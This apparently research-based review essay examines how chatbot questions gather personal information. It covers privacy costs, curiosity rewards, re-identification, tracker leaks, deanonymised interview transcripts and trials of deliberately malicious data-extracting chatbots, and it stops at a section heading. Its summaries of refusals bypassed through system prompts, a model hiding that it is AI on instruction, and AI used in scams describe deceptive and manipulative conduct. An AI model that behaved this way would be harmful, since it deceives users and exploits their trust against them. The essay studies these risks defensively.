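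### The missing price of privacy

Most of these methods penalise questions for taking up a person's attention but not for intruding on their privacy. Zhang and colleagues penalise effort and avoidability, while Wang and colleagues penalise delay, searching, notifying the person and answering. Under either system, a question about someone's health receives no larger a penalty than an equally clear and useful question about the colour of a ribbon. Zhang and colleagues also don't count identity checks towards the budget, although customers usually prove who they are by giving personal information.

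Privacy could enter the rule as another cost:

ask if expected gain > attention cost + privacy cost

One way to estimate a question's privacy harm is to multiply the chance that the answer reaches the wrong people by the damage that would result, then add any discomfort the person feels in disclosing it. Suppose an assistant is booking a dinner, and knowing what the guest can't eat is worth 6. The question "Do you have any medical conditions?" takes 1 in attention. If there is a 1% chance that the answer leaks, and a leak would do 300 in damage, the privacy harm is 3 and the net benefit is 2. "Is there anything you can't eat?" gets the same useful information and takes the same attention. If its privacy harm is only 0.5, the net benefit is 4.5. Without the privacy term, both questions would have a net benefit of 5.

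The extra term also changes the value of the alternatives to asking. An agent that searches someone's email for a preference avoids interrupting them but may read a lot of private correspondence. A cap on the number of questions could favour broad ones, since "Tell me about your situation" counts as one question but may reveal far more than three narrow ones. Guessing can also expose private information, for example if the assistant sends medical results to the wrong Anna.

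In Park and colleagues' model, privacy and usefulness are hard to separate. The researchers suggest that the system should ask about individual preferences rather than a user's group, partly because a traveller may not want to reveal their finances. But one answer about museums or restaurants is useful because it reveals the group, and the researchers note that preferences may be tied to income, race or gender. A question that seems innocuous can therefore greatly reduce a user's privacy.

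The harms and benefits of a question would be difficult to quantify. Two answers may be harmless separately but identify someone together, so the harm depends on what the person has already disclosed. The operator also chooses the values, while the user bears the harm, and an operator that profits from learning about users may count their answers as a benefit. Finally, if every harm has a finite value, a large enough benefit could justify any question. Where that is unacceptable, as when an employer wants to ask an applicant about a disability, the system needs a fixed prohibition that applies before it weighs harms against benefits.

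## How can ordinary questions collect more personal information than a task needs?

A chatbot can collect unnecessary personal information even if its operator doesn't want it. Suppose a woman asks for a week of quick dinners, and the chatbot asks how she gets to work, who she lives with and what her job is. She replies that she takes the ferry, has twin boys and is a dentist. The chatbot only needed to know when she gets home and how many people will be eating.

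### Why people answer

The woman would probably never have mentioned her job if the chatbot hadn't asked. Once it asks, she has to decline to answer if she wants to keep it private. That takes some effort, and she may worry that declining will get her worse recipes.

People often give details they know are optional. Computer Weekly's *Web surfers keen to compromise own privacy, study finds* describes a study in which people filled in optional fields on a web form. Many said they did so out of habit, and some couldn't remember entering the information. A chatbot's question may be even harder to skip because it is rarely labeled "optional".

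Users who refuse to answer a chatbot's questions can also get less help. Surfshark (2026) describes a test in which ChatGPT repeatedly asked a user for tax details and stopped offering estimates when the user refused. Gemini responded to a refusal with a "cheat sheet" so the user could work out the figures without it. Surfshark sells privacy software and this is only one example, but a chatbot can evidently sometimes help without the details it asks for.

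Studies disagree on whether people tell machines more than they tell other people. Lucas and colleagues found that people were more willing to share personal information with a machine-operated agent than with a human-operated one, according to *The Potential of Chatbots for Emotional Support and Promoting Mental Well-Being*. In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot*, five of 15 participants felt more comfortable or more willing to share because they didn't feel observed or judged. Most respondents in *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025) said they were at least as comfortable discussing topics such as money and crime with an AI interviewer as with a human, though people who feel comfortable don't necessarily disclose more.

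Other results point the opposite way. In *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*, Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues (2026) asked 373 people to imagine a mental health consultation that ended with the question, "Do you ever see or hear things that others don't?" Average willingness to disclose was 4.8 for a doctor in person, 4.2 for a doctor online and 3.9 for a chatbot. The difference between the online doctor and the chatbot could be due to chance, and it is hard to interpret because people in the online doctor group tended to agree that they had chatted with a machine. PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* reports a study of 22 adults, who disclosed more to a chatbot when they thought it was a person. *Audio, video, chat, email, or survey* found no systematic difference in disclosure between those five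 interview methods.

There is therefore no good evidence that people reveal more just because a machine asks the question, but a machine can easily ask more questions. In Guven and colleagues' experiment, the AI interviewer asked more than twice as many questions as the human interviewers. Students wrote 65% more text in total for the AI, although their individual answers were, if anything, shorter. Five of the 20 students interviewed by AI used a button to skip questions, while none of the 21 interviewed by humans did. Some people may find it less awkward to decline a machine's questions, at least when the screen offers an easy way to do it.

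### Rewards for learning about the user

Training can encourage a system to find out about its users. In *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to teach simulated students, each of whom preferred one of two ways of learning. The researchers didn't tell the model which one a student preferred, because they wanted it to find out and adapt its lesson.

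After each exchange, a second model read the conversation so far and estimated how likely each learning style was. The teacher then received a reward:

reward = p(after) − p(before)

where p is the probability that the second model gave to the student's true learning style. Suppose the estimate starts at 50%. The teacher asks, "How do you like to learn?", the student says, "By building things," and the estimate rises to 90%. The teacher earns 0.4 for that question. It earns nothing for a question that leaves the estimate unchanged. The researchers multiplied this reward by nine and added it to the usual reward for a good lesson.

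The method made the lessons more personal. Another model compared them with lessons from a teacher trained without the extra reward, and rated them better personalised in 75% of comparisons but better overall in only 40%. A variant based on the logarithm of p was rated better personalised in 74% of comparisons and better overall in 57.5%.

Wan and colleagues define six versions of the reward, and none contains a term for how sensitive the information is. They mention privacy only as a subject for future work. The omission probably did no harm in their experiment, because a learning style is rarely sensitive. But the same formula would give just as much reward to an equally informative question about a diagnosis.

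In a conversation that ends, these rewards add up to the final value of p minus its starting value. The system therefore gets more reward for knowing more about the user, even if it never uses what it learned. The researchers cite a theorem showing that a reward of this form doesn't change which strategy is best, and so shouldn't give the system a reason to ask needless questions, but only if the conversation never ends or the trainer takes the extra reward back at the end.

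How much personal information the AI system asks for depends on what the second model has to predict. Wan and colleagues also designed a task about exercise advice, in which each simulated user had 20 attributes, including age, occupation and physical limitations. Only five affected which exercise was best. The second model predicts the best exercise, so a question about the other 15 attributes would bring little reward. If it had to predict the user's whole profile, all 20 would be worth asking about. The researchers ran this task only with a scripted agent, so it is unclear what a trained agent would ask.

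Later methods differ in whether they account for privacy. *RPS* (2026) aims to draw out information that the user is concealing, and rewards a model for each step that brings its estimate closer to that information. *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (2026) describes a web agent that asks about preferences partly to help with later tasks, so it deliberately asks for more than the current task needs. But its method includes one penalty for asking questions and another for the risk of disclosure. When the researchers removed the question penalty, the agent asked 1.79 times as many questions. When they removed the disclosure penalty instead, their measure of disclosure risk rose from 0.058 to 0.092, so a penalty for interrupting people can't replace one for intruding on their privacy.

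### How harmless answers combine

None of the woman's three answers about her dinners seems very revealing. But suppose she lives in an area with 500,000 adults and the answers are as common as assumed in the table.

| Answer | Share of adults it fits | Adults expected to fit all answers so far |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the ferry to work | 1 in 100 | 5,000 |
| Lives with twin boys | 1 in 200 | 25 |
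| Is a dentist | 1 in 1,000 | 0.025 |

The last figure means there is only about a 2.5% chance that anyone else in the area fits all three answers. The calculation assumes the answers are unrelated. If dentists are especially likely to take the ferry, for example, more people will match.

Narrower questions would have revealed much less. If one adult in ten gets home at about half past six, and one in five cooks for three people, 10,000 adults fit both answers. The chatbot could plan the same dinners from those two answers, and it had no reason to ask about her job.

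Being the only match doesn't reveal the woman's name, but someone could find it by comparing her answers with public information, such as a dental practice's website that mentions her twins. Researchers have known for decades that a few facts can single people out. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites a well-known estimate that postcode, birth date and gender are enough to distinguish 87% of the US population. Matching such facts to names used to require organised data or a lot of work by a skilled investigator.

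In 2023, Staab and colleagues showed that language models could infer attributes such as age, location and occupation from indirect clues in ordinary text, a result that *Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026) summarises. Lermen and colleagues had an AI agent search the web for the people behind 338 accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum, after removing names, links and other direct identifiers from the profiles. The agent correctly named 67% of the users, and 90% of the names it gave were right. Each search cost between $1 and $4. These users had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn pages, so they may have been less careful about anonymity than most people. The researchers expect typical anonymous accounts to be harder to identify.

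An answer can also expose something private about a person whose name is already known. If an assistant asks about food before booking a flight and then requests a kosher meal, the airline can guess the passenger's religion. *InferPriv* (2026) tests for this kind of leak by giving a model only the message an assistant sends and asking it for up to three guesses about the writer's private attributes. According to *Position* (2025), a review of research on privacy and language models, only 5.8% of published work deals with such indirect inferences.

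*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) notes that leaks of personal attributes can accumulate over repeated interactions. The woman might mention the ferry in March and her twins in June, and a chatbot with access to both conversations could combine the two details. She would find it hard to judge the risk of the second answer, because that risk depends on what she said months earlier.

### Where the answers end up

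After the dinner is planned, the assistant may also keep the woman's answers in its memory, and its operator may keep them in logs or use them as training data. *Hidden Risks of Jev* describes how researchers have recovered private information from AI agents' memories by querying the agents, and have got models to reproduce personal information from their training data.

Advertisers have a reason to want the answers too. In 2024, Privacy International's *From chatbots to adbots* warned that chat logs could help them target people. It reported that Microsoft planned to base advertisements in its Copilot chatbot on the whole conversation instead of just the latest message. An answer given early in a conversation could then affect the advertisements shown much later.

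Information can also reach advertising companies through trackers on the chatbot's website. Trackers are pieces of code from other companies, such as Google and Meta, that measure how people use a website or help to target advertisements. In *Penny for Your Prompts*, Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026) audited 42 chat platforms, 25 for general use and 17 for education, health or legal help. They found that 21 platforms sent conversation titles to trackers, and nine sent users' messages word for word.

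The leaks came mostly from ordinary tracking tools. Many chatbots use a short summary of the conversation as the web page's title, and a tracker that routinely records page titles sends that summary to the tracker's owner. The title of a page on a shop's website might be "Men's Running Shoes", but a chatbot's page title could describe someone's symptoms. The platform You.com put the user's message in the page's web address, which trackers also collect.

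On 15 of the 21 platforms, at least one company received both the conversation's title or text and the user's email address. In eight of these cases, the two arrived together or with a shared identifier, so the company could link them directly. AI Lawyer, a legal assistant, sent both in the same request to Meta and ByteDance, which goes against the norms of a legal consultation.

Bekos and colleagues measured leaks of chats in general and did not look separately at answers to a chatbot's questions. They typed their own requests, including one about the weather and one about anxiety. A chat's title usually summarises the opening request, so it might not include an answer given later. But on three platforms, the researchers found Microsoft Clarity, a tool that records visitors' sessions and can capture the conversation text visible on the page, probably including answers.

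The researchers accepted all tracking and tested only free web versions from one US location, so users who refuse cookies or pay for an account may be less exposed. The audit also doesn't establish what the recipients did with the data. Some of the leaks were easy to fix. ChatGPT and Grok removed the trackers during the study, and TheLawGPT changed its settings after the researchers contacted it.

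### Research interviews run by AI

These problems can arise together in AI-run research interviews. In December 2025, Anthropic published partly redacted transcripts of 1,250 interviews that its AI tool, Anthropic Interviewer, had conducted with professionals about their use of AI. The tool began its interviews with 125 scientists by asking them to describe a recent research project from the first idea to the final output. This was a sensible way to learn how they used AI, but a detailed description of a project can identify the person who did it.

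In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) selected the 24 interviews in which scientists mentioned published work and used a language model to search the web for it. The search found the publications described in six of them. Some were theses, which have only one author and therefore identify the interviewee. In several cases, the AI interviewer's follow-up questions drew out the details that made the project recognisable. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than $0.50.

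Others have since found more matches. Lermen and colleagues' agent identified nine of 33 scientists who had discussed past research. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) examined all 1,250 interviews and verified 43 matches, or 3.4%. This rate is probably lower because most interviewees weren't scientists and had no published project to describe. None of these researchers had a list of the participants' names, so they couldn't confirm how many people they had identified correctly or missed.

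Wen and Li created 822 synthetic interviews based on public information about real people whose names they knew. They removed direct identifiers and asked AI models to name each person. The best models succeeded in 47% to 48% of cases. Of the personal details that surfaced in these interviews, 52% came after the first of eight rounds of questions, so an interviewer that stopped after one round would have collected fewer details to match to a person. These people had all posted about themselves online and may be easier to find than most.

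Being identified could harm the people Anthropic interviewed. Some of the scientists doubted their own technical skills, criticised colleagues or described uses of AI that their employers or journals might not allow. When Li reported the problem, Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the public release of their transcripts, and that it had advised them not to share identifying details if they wanted to stay anonymous. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

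Consent matters, but this advice was hard to follow because the scientists had to describe their research in detail while working out which details a search engine could match. The script for the general workforce also included the line "anything you share won't be personally attributed to you", which people could easily take as a promise of anonymity.

Much of the personal information in such interviews may be unnecessary. *Disclose with Care* (Li, Xiao and Li, 2026) describes a study in which a chatbot interviewed 188 people about using AI in job interviews, with instructions to draw out "a concrete personal story". Afterwards, one group could edit their transcripts freely, and another also saw personal details highlighted with suggested replacements, such as "local school district" for the district's name. The group that saw the highlighting removed 41% of these details, with no significant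 loss in the quality of their answers. The group that edited without it slightly increased the number of personal details. They may have seen no reason to remove the details, or may not have noticed that they were identifying.

Li and colleagues say their results confirm that people overshare with chatbots, but they didn't compare the chatbot with a human interviewer or a form. The chatbot also asked people directly about their education and current jobs, so many of the details they shared were answers to its questions.

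Guven and colleagues took more precautions with their 41 students. They ran the AI interviewer on their own computers, so no outside company received the answers, and they kept the transcripts private. They also withheld each student's background information, because the combination of age, gender, region of origin, course and degree level was almost enough to identify individuals in such a small group.

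### When advice depends on the answer

Some advice would be unsafe without personal questions. If someone asks a chatbot how much ibuprofen to take for a sore knee, it should find out whether they take a blood thinner, since the combination can cause serious bleeding. In the United States, a noncitizen's guilty plea to a minor offence can lead to deportation, so a legal chatbot may need to ask about immigration status. Alsaad and colleagues note that suitable health advice depends on information such as a person's medical history and habits. If people are less willing to share this information with a chatbot, they may get worse advice.

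This justifies asking only for information that could change the advice. The person with the sore knee doesn't have to give their name or employer. The chatbot can also state the condition and let them check privately whether it applies: "Don't take ibuprofen with a blood thinner unless your doctor has approved it." A legal chatbot can likewise warn every user that a guilty plea may affect the immigration status of people who aren't citizens.

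A conditional answer works only if people know whether the condition applies to them. Someone who takes warfarin may not know that it is a blood thinner, and blood thinners are not the only medicines that can be dangerous with ibuprofen. Asking for a full list of medicines may therefore be safer than asking about one type, even though the list reveals more about the person's health.

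## How much can a chatbot built to extract personal information obtain?

A chatbot may ask for a full list of someone's medicines because safe advice depends on it, or because its operator plans to sell the answers. The user sees the same question in both cases. Researchers have built chatbots with this kind of hidden purpose and tested them on volunteers, many of whom gave away personal information.

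In *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues warned that conversational systems could exploit users' trust to obtain private information. In their example, someone asks what to cook for dinner, and the chatbot responds with a clarifying question, saying that it depends on their mood and asking how they are feeling. The answer might improve the recipe, but it also reveals the person's state of mind to the operator. The researchers, most of whom worked at the AI company DeepMind, classed this as an "anticipated" risk because they did not yet know how likely it was.

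An operator now needs very little skill to build a chatbot that extracts personal information. Platforms such as OpenAI's GPT Store let people publish a chatbot by writing a system prompt for an existing model. The GPT Store alone has more than three million chatbots.

### Four ways of asking

Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, tested such chatbots in a randomised trial with 502 participants. They wrote four system prompts:

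- The benign chatbot had an ordinary prompt that told it to chat with users.
- The direct chatbot had instructions to ask openly for personal information throughout the conversation.
- The user-benefit chatbot had instructions to help with the person's request first and then ask.
- The reciprocal chatbot had the same instructions as the user-benefit one, but also had to offer sympathy, tell short stories about other people's experiences, and assure users of confidentiality.

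The researchers ran each prompt on three open models, which people can download and run themselves: Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B (7B means 7 billion parameters, the adjustable values inside a model). All three refused a plain instruction to ask users for personal information, but the researchers got past the refusals using only the system prompt.

Participants came from Prolific, a website for paid studies, and knew only that the study was about their experience of talking to a chatbot. Each person talked to one of the 12 chatbots, assigned at random, about any topic they liked. They then answered questions about trust and privacy. Afterwards, the researchers explained the study's real purpose and let them withdraw their data. A language model counted the personal details in each conversation.

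| Chatbot | Personal details obtained | Conversations in which people expressed discomfort | People caught giving false details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Almost none from most people | Not reported | 3 |
| Direct | Most, level with user-benefit | 34% | 16 |
| User-benefit | Most, level with direct | 19% | 17 |
| Reciprocal | Fewer than direct or user-benefit, more than benign | None | 4 |

The researchers had expected the user-benefit chatbots to collect the most personal information, but these collected no more than the direct ones. One reason may be that the two types behaved alike. In 54% of conversations, the direct chatbots helped with the user's request before asking for personal information, although nobody had told them to.

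People gave the direct and user-benefit chatbots a lot of information but didn't like being asked for it. They rated these chatbots' questions as less relevant and less justified than those of the other two, and they rated the privacy risk as higher. One participant wrote, "I felt like I was being interrogated." Another asked a user-benefit chatbot for advice on changing jobs and expected it to ask about their skills, which would have been a useful clarifying question, but it asked for their name and age.

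The reciprocal chatbots caused much less suspicion. People trusted them about as much as the benign ones and found their questions about as relevant and justified. One participant said the chatbot had asked for personal information so politely that they "didn't really mind". A few disliked the chatbot's stories about other people's experiences, which they called "inauthentic". One told the chatbot, "You don't need it. You're just an AI."

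The paper's abstract calls social strategies like this one "the most effective while minimizing perceived risks". That can only refer to the balance between how much a chatbot collects and how much suspicion it causes, since the reciprocal chatbots obtained fewer details than the direct and user-benefit ones. The reciprocal chatbots didn't ask significantly less often, so the difference probably lies in what they asked. Asking for someone's name, age and city yields three countable details at once, while asking about a problem they have just described may yield a long story that contains only one or two.

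An operator might still prefer the reciprocal chatbot. False details are worth little, and an operator usually can't tell which ones are false. People who feel interrogated can also leave, which participants in a paid study had less reason to do.

### Larger models and faster questions

Llama 3 70B obtained significantly more personal information than either of the smaller models, partly because Mistral 7B often stopped following its instructions. Mistral 7B usually asked for personal details in the first two or three exchanges, but once the user asked something, it tended to answer and not return to its own questions.

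Llama 3 8B asked for personal data about as often as the 70B model but obtained less. The larger model gave better advice and responded more closely to what people had said. It also asked several questions at a time. One participant, who was looking for work and mentioned video games, got three questions in one reply about the games and freelancing, and answered, "Why do you ask so many questions?" People who used the 70B model agreed more strongly that it had asked for too much personal data, but they didn't rate it as riskier or less trustworthy. Annoyance at the number of questions therefore may not make people more careful about their privacy.

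### The comparison with a form

Zhan and colleagues also tested whether a chatbot collects more than an ordinary web form. They invited another 50 people to enter personal details in a form before a conversation, in return for a more personalised experience. The form said that this was optional.

| | Form | User-benefit chatbot, 70B | Reciprocal chatbot, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who disclosed something | 12 of 50 (24%) | 39 of 40 (98%) | 40 of 43 (93%) |
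| Requests answered | 3 of 50 people (6%) filled in every field | 84% of questions | 88% of questions |

The paper reports that more than 90% of people disclosed something to the malicious chatbots, but this figure covers only the two in the table. The researchers chose those two because they had been the most successful at getting people to disclose information. The figure might have been lower for Mistral 7B, which often stopped asking.

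The second row of the table compares two different measures. Someone who filled in 12 of the form's 15 fields would count as a failure, while someone who answered 12 of a chatbot's 15 questions would count as 80% in its average. The form also had a single button that let people skip everything. A chatbot with a button marked "continue without sharing personal details" might collect much less.

The chatbots' advantage was clearer in the kind of information they obtained. The form's open question produced three answers, one of which was "I like country music". When one participant asked the reciprocal chatbot for honeymoon advice, it asked about the relationship, and the participant told it that the couple had met at 16 and that the participant's mother still opposed the marriage. A form would be unlikely to ask for these details. The answer also revealed something about the mother, who had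 not agreed to take part.

All three people who completed the whole form gave false information, and so did one of the other nine. The form therefore obtained accurate details from only about eight of the 50 people.

### How far the results reach

The trial's most widely quoted figure comes from King's College London's *AI Chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information* (2025), which reported that malicious chatbots can get people to reveal "up to 12.5 times more" personal information. The ratio is so large partly because the benign chatbots obtained so little. If people gave a benign chatbot an average of 0.4 details and a malicious one 5, the ratio would be 12.5, although the malicious chatbot might have obtained little more than an age, a country and a few hobbies.

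Those were the most common disclosures, followed by gender, nationality and job title. People gave details such as health conditions and income less often. The trial counted each detail equally, so a favourite sport added as much to the total as a diagnosis. This could overstate the harm, but a count can also understate it. When Zhan and colleagues tried to anonymise the conversations for publication, they found that a few dates and career moves could be enough to identify someone, and decided not to publish the conversations.

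The trial also had no benign chatbot that regularly asked for personal information. The difference in how much information the malicious and benign chatbots collected therefore combines the effect of asking with the effect of asking for the operator's benefit. A well-meant health chatbot that asks four questions before it answers might collect just as much. The trial shows that an operator can obtain personal information by having a chatbot ask for it, but not how much the hidden purpose adds.

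The evidence that people told the reciprocal chatbots the truth comes mostly from their own reports. The researchers tried to check a sample of 140 people against the demographic details they had given Prolific, but could do so for only 61. Of these, 41 said they had given false data, and 40 of them had. The other 20 said their data was real, but three had given details that didn't match. Some of those mismatches may come from outdated Prolific records, but they suggest that people gave the chatbots somewhat more false information than they admitted. The low rate of false data among users of the benign chatbots also means little, since those chatbots seldom asked for anything people might want to hide.

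The participants may not have behaved as they would at home. Prolific paid them, they had completed at least 500 earlier tasks, and they may have trusted a university to protect their answers. But many lied to the chatbot about details that the researchers could already see in their Prolific records, so they apparently weren't treating it as just another part of a safe study. Each person had only one conversation. A chatbot that someone uses for months could learn far more, or could gradually make them suspicious.

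The models date from 2023 and 2024, and even the largest is far weaker than those available in late 2026. The researchers also gave the same system prompts to GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, and got similar replies to sample messages, but no participants talked to it. If the larger model's advantage extends to newer models, current ones would obtain more personal information, unless they are also better at refusing such instructions.

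*RealityTest* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that they are. It tested whether models admit to being AI when someone asks. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in almost 90% of conversations with no special instructions, but in fewer than 5% when a single sentence in its instructions told it not to. A model that hides being an AI might still refuse to collect personal data, but the result shows that a fairly recent model will follow an operator's instruction to deceive the user.

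### Later and related trials

The Prolific participants mostly gave away everyday details. In *Power of Words*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025) tested whether a chatbot could obtain a kind of information its operator chose in advance. In November 2024, 84 people in China, mostly students, each had nine conversations about study, work or everyday life. GPT-4o wrote all the chatbots' replies. Every chatbot had a hidden instruction to obtain personal information, and most also used one of six persuasion strategies.

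According to the paper, the chatbots obtained at least one detail of the chosen kind in 61.7% of conversations with persuasion and 20.2% without it, hence its headline increase of 205%. But the paper also gives a rate of 32.7% without persuasion, and rates of 46% to 73% for the six approaches. Those six rates average about 57%, so on these figures persuasion raised the success rate by about 75%, not 205%.

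The chatbots obtained information about people's lifestyles in 98% of the conversations where that was the aim, compared with 44% for authenticating information, which people use to prove who they are. Chatbots that tried to collect any kind of personal information never obtained authenticating information, so an operator who wants it apparently has to target it specifically. One participant who had asked for help with exam revision gave the chatbot a phone number. Another refused to give it a work password because company policy forbade sharing it. People may find it easier to follow a firm rule made in advance than to judge each question separately.

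Zhang and colleagues didn't check whether any of these details were true, so an invented phone number would count as a success. Participants trusted the most successful chatbot about as much as the one without persuasion, but the study had no chatbot without a hidden purpose, so the ratings don't show whether people would have trusted an honest one more. They conclude that small models are enough for this kind of attack, because changing which of three models planned the conversation made no significant difference. But GPT-4o still wrote the messages participants read, and in the trial by Zhan and colleagues, where each model did all the work, the largest one obtained the most.

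Interviews support the finding that sympathy encourages disclosure. In *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026), almost all participants reported sharing more when a chatbot seemed empathetic, including details about grief and trauma. But one person felt manipulated when a chatbot responded to their frustration and ignored the problem behind it. The reciprocal chatbots in the randomised trial had instructions to help as well as to sympathise, which may be why so few people objected to them.

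Warnings make people less likely to disclose sensitive information, but many still do. *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2024) describes a system based on GPT-4-Turbo that telephoned people and tried to talk them into giving up sensitive information. The 240 participants played employees of an invented company, in four groups whose warnings about fraudulent calls ranged from none to strong. The system obtained sensitive information from 77% of the people who received no warning and 33% of those who received the strongest. Because the information was fictitious, participants may have been less careful than they would be with a real bank account. The difference between the groups is more informative than either percentage, because the information was fictitious for every group.

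A person who opens a chatbot to plan a holiday gets no such warning. William Seymour, one of the researchers behind the 502-participant trial, said that because chatbots are still fairly new, people can be less aware that there might be an ulterior motive behind an interaction (quoted in Euronews, 2025).

### What criminals do with chatbots

The best evidence of real use comes from romance scams, in which a criminal befriends someone online over weeks or months and then persuades them to put money into a fake investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in these operations in Southeast Asia, many of them victims of trafficking. The researchers began asking about AI in 2024, and all 34 people they interviewed from then on said that they or their colleagues used ChatGPT every day. Workers pasted in a target's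 messages to get a draft reply, used it to translate, or asked it to make their own messages sound more natural. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025) reports that the Reuters journalist Poppy McPherson separately documented people who were abducted and forced to use language models in this way.

These scams also show why an age or a hobby can matter. One trafficking survivor told Gressel and colleagues that workers had to find out each target's name, age, job, city, family background, hobbies, daily schedule and investment experience within the first few conversations. The scammers then decided whether the person was worth pursuing. In the randomised trial, several of these details were among those that people gave the chatbots most readily, and they seemed fairly harmless there.

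In the scam operations that Gressel and colleagues studied, a human still ran the conversation. Insiders reported some automation of opening messages, but none described a scam that a language model carried out from start to finish. In 2021, Weidinger and colleagues noted that most scams switched from an automated opening to a human once the victim replied, and predicted that language models might extend the automation. By 2025, this had begun to happen only in small trials.

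To test whether a model could do more, Gressel and colleagues asked volunteers to exchange messages with two new acquaintances for a week. Both appeared to be human, but one was an AI system running mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On the last day, each acquaintance asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Of the 22 people who finished the study, 46% installed it for the AI and 18% for the human. They also reported trusting the AI more.

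This experiment measured whether people would do what an acquaintance asked, not how much personal information they gave away. The percentages represent about ten and four of the 22 people. The human partners recommended a different app from the AI's. They were university staff with six hours of training who took part as one of their normal duties, and a professional scammer might have done better. Still, some volunteers became attached to the AI. One briefly suspected it, accepted its explanation that it was typing between work projects, and was upset to learn that their new friend wasn't real.

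In all these cases, criminals used a general chatbot to write to people elsewhere. In the randomised trial, by contrast, people came to the chatbots for help, and the chatbots questioned them on the operator's behalf. Zhan and colleagues cite research showing that third parties can collect conversations from chatbots in OpenAI's store, and that some of these chatbots break its privacy rules. This shows that the opportunity exists, but not that the chatbots' makers designed the questions to draw out personal information, which would be hard to prove without seeing the system prompt.

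The insiders said that cost has held back full automation because trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying for a model. That may change, since in 2024 the telephone system built by Figueiredo and colleagues already cost between $0.50 and $1.16 for each person who gave up sensitive information.

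## What can dataset filtering and automatic checks prevent?

Developers can try to prevent bad questions by removing examples of them from the training data, training the model to prefer better ones, forbidding them in the system prompt, or having another program check each question just before the user sees it. If a bad question still reaches the user, a warning may stop them from revealing too much in their reply.

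A safeguard that looks only at a question's wording can't tell whether a chatbot has a good reason to ask it. A hospital's chatbot may need to ask "Do you live alone?" to plan how a patient will manage after an operation. A chatbot that recommends films has no reason to ask the same question, and the answer could be useful to a burglar.

### Filtering the training data

Dataset filtering often starts with a list of words. In *Qsnail*, Lei, Pang and colleagues (2024) collected about 30,000 forms from two Chinese survey websites to train models that write questionnaires. They used keywords to pick out the real surveys and remove entries containing people's names, then deleted duplicates, which left 13,168 questionnaires. When they checked 100 of these by hand for quality and privacy, five failed. At that rate, about 660 of the 13,168 would fail, but with such a small sample, the true number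 could be roughly 200 to 1,500.

Removing names protects the people named in the data, but it doesn't change what a model learns to ask. Lei and colleagues kept questions about age and gender, which survey researchers need, and had people score questionnaires from 1 to 5 on whether they included enough of these questions. Training a small model, ChatGLM-6B, on the data raised its score from 2.88 to 3.50. This is an improvement for surveys, but asking users their age and gender would be intrusive in a chatbot that recommends films.

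Developers also use toxicity classifiers, which score text for insults, threats or sexual content, but "Do you live alone?" would pass. A language model can apply a broader definition of harm, but that definition has to cover harm caused by asking a question. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), a model screened 40,000 questions from the website Quora and flagged 1,864 as harmful. The screening criterion was whether answering a question would do harm, which might catch a request for bomb-making instructions but not a chatbot's needless question about someone's home.

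Human reviewers can judge context if they have it and have time to consider it. For *ELI-Why* (2025), researchers reviewed 30,671 computer-generated "why" questions about the world in about 12 hours, removing invalid or toxic ones. If one person reviewed them all, each question got about 1.4 seconds. That is enough time to notice a slur, but not to read a conversation and decide whether the assistant needed the information it asked for.

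Even a perfect dataset filter would not prevent every harmful question, because a model can produce questions that were not in its training data. Zhan and colleagues got ordinary models to press people for their names and ages by changing only the system prompt.

### What filters remove by mistake

Filters can also delete text that a model should learn from. The word list used to clean C4, a large collection of web text, removes a disproportionate amount of African American Language, according to *Data Caricatures* (2025). *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) compared the share of mentions of people that different filtering methods removed, and concluded that detecting harmful content couldn't explain some of the losses. A model trained on the remaining text may understand some users less well, so it may have to ask them more questions or make worse guesses.

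Filtering can also remove health questions. *Bridging Information Gaps with Comprehensive Answers* (2025) removed 24 follow-up questions on topics such as self-harm and crime from its dataset, because language models would probably refuse to answer them. These were only about 1% of the set, but a model also needs examples of how to ask a distressed person whether they are safe, and a filter like this would remove those examples. These studies don't measure how filtering changes the clarifying questions a model asks, so the harm is plausible but unproven.

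### Ratings and instructions

Preference training can take context into account, because raters who see the whole conversation can penalize a film chatbot for asking "Do you live alone?" and reward a hospital's chatbot for asking the same question.

This works best if raters agree on what is intrusive, and people often disagree about privacy. For *LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation?* (2025), Meisenbacher, Klymenko and Matthes had 677 people from 45 countries rate texts such as emails, reviews and medical questions from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely private). Their agreement was 0.39, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. A model trained on average ratings would therefore be too forward for some users and too cautious for others.

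No published study seems to have tested preference training for appropriate clarifying questions. The closest evidence comes from *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow*, whose web agent had a lower disclosure risk when its training penalized that risk. *Personalized Query Auto-Completion for Long and Short-Term Interests with Adaptive Detoxification Generation* (2025) describes a related method for search boxes, which trains a model to suggest nothing when someone has typed a lot of sexual or politically sensitive text, but to make suggestions as usual when the text is only misspelled. An assistant could similarly learn when not to ask a question.

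A system prompt needs no training, and it can state the context directly: "You recommend films. Don't ask about the user's home or family." But instructions can conflict. Under its prompt, the robot interviewer in *Applying General Turn-taking Models to Conversational Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) may ask at most three follow-up questions per topic and must not ask for sensitive information. It must also keep people talking about times they disobeyed or manipulated someone, and not let them change the subject. It would be hard to do that without drawing out something sensitive.

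Models also follow such instructions imperfectly, as the AI interviewer in Austin and colleagues' survey did with its limit on follow-up questions.

### Checking a question before it appears

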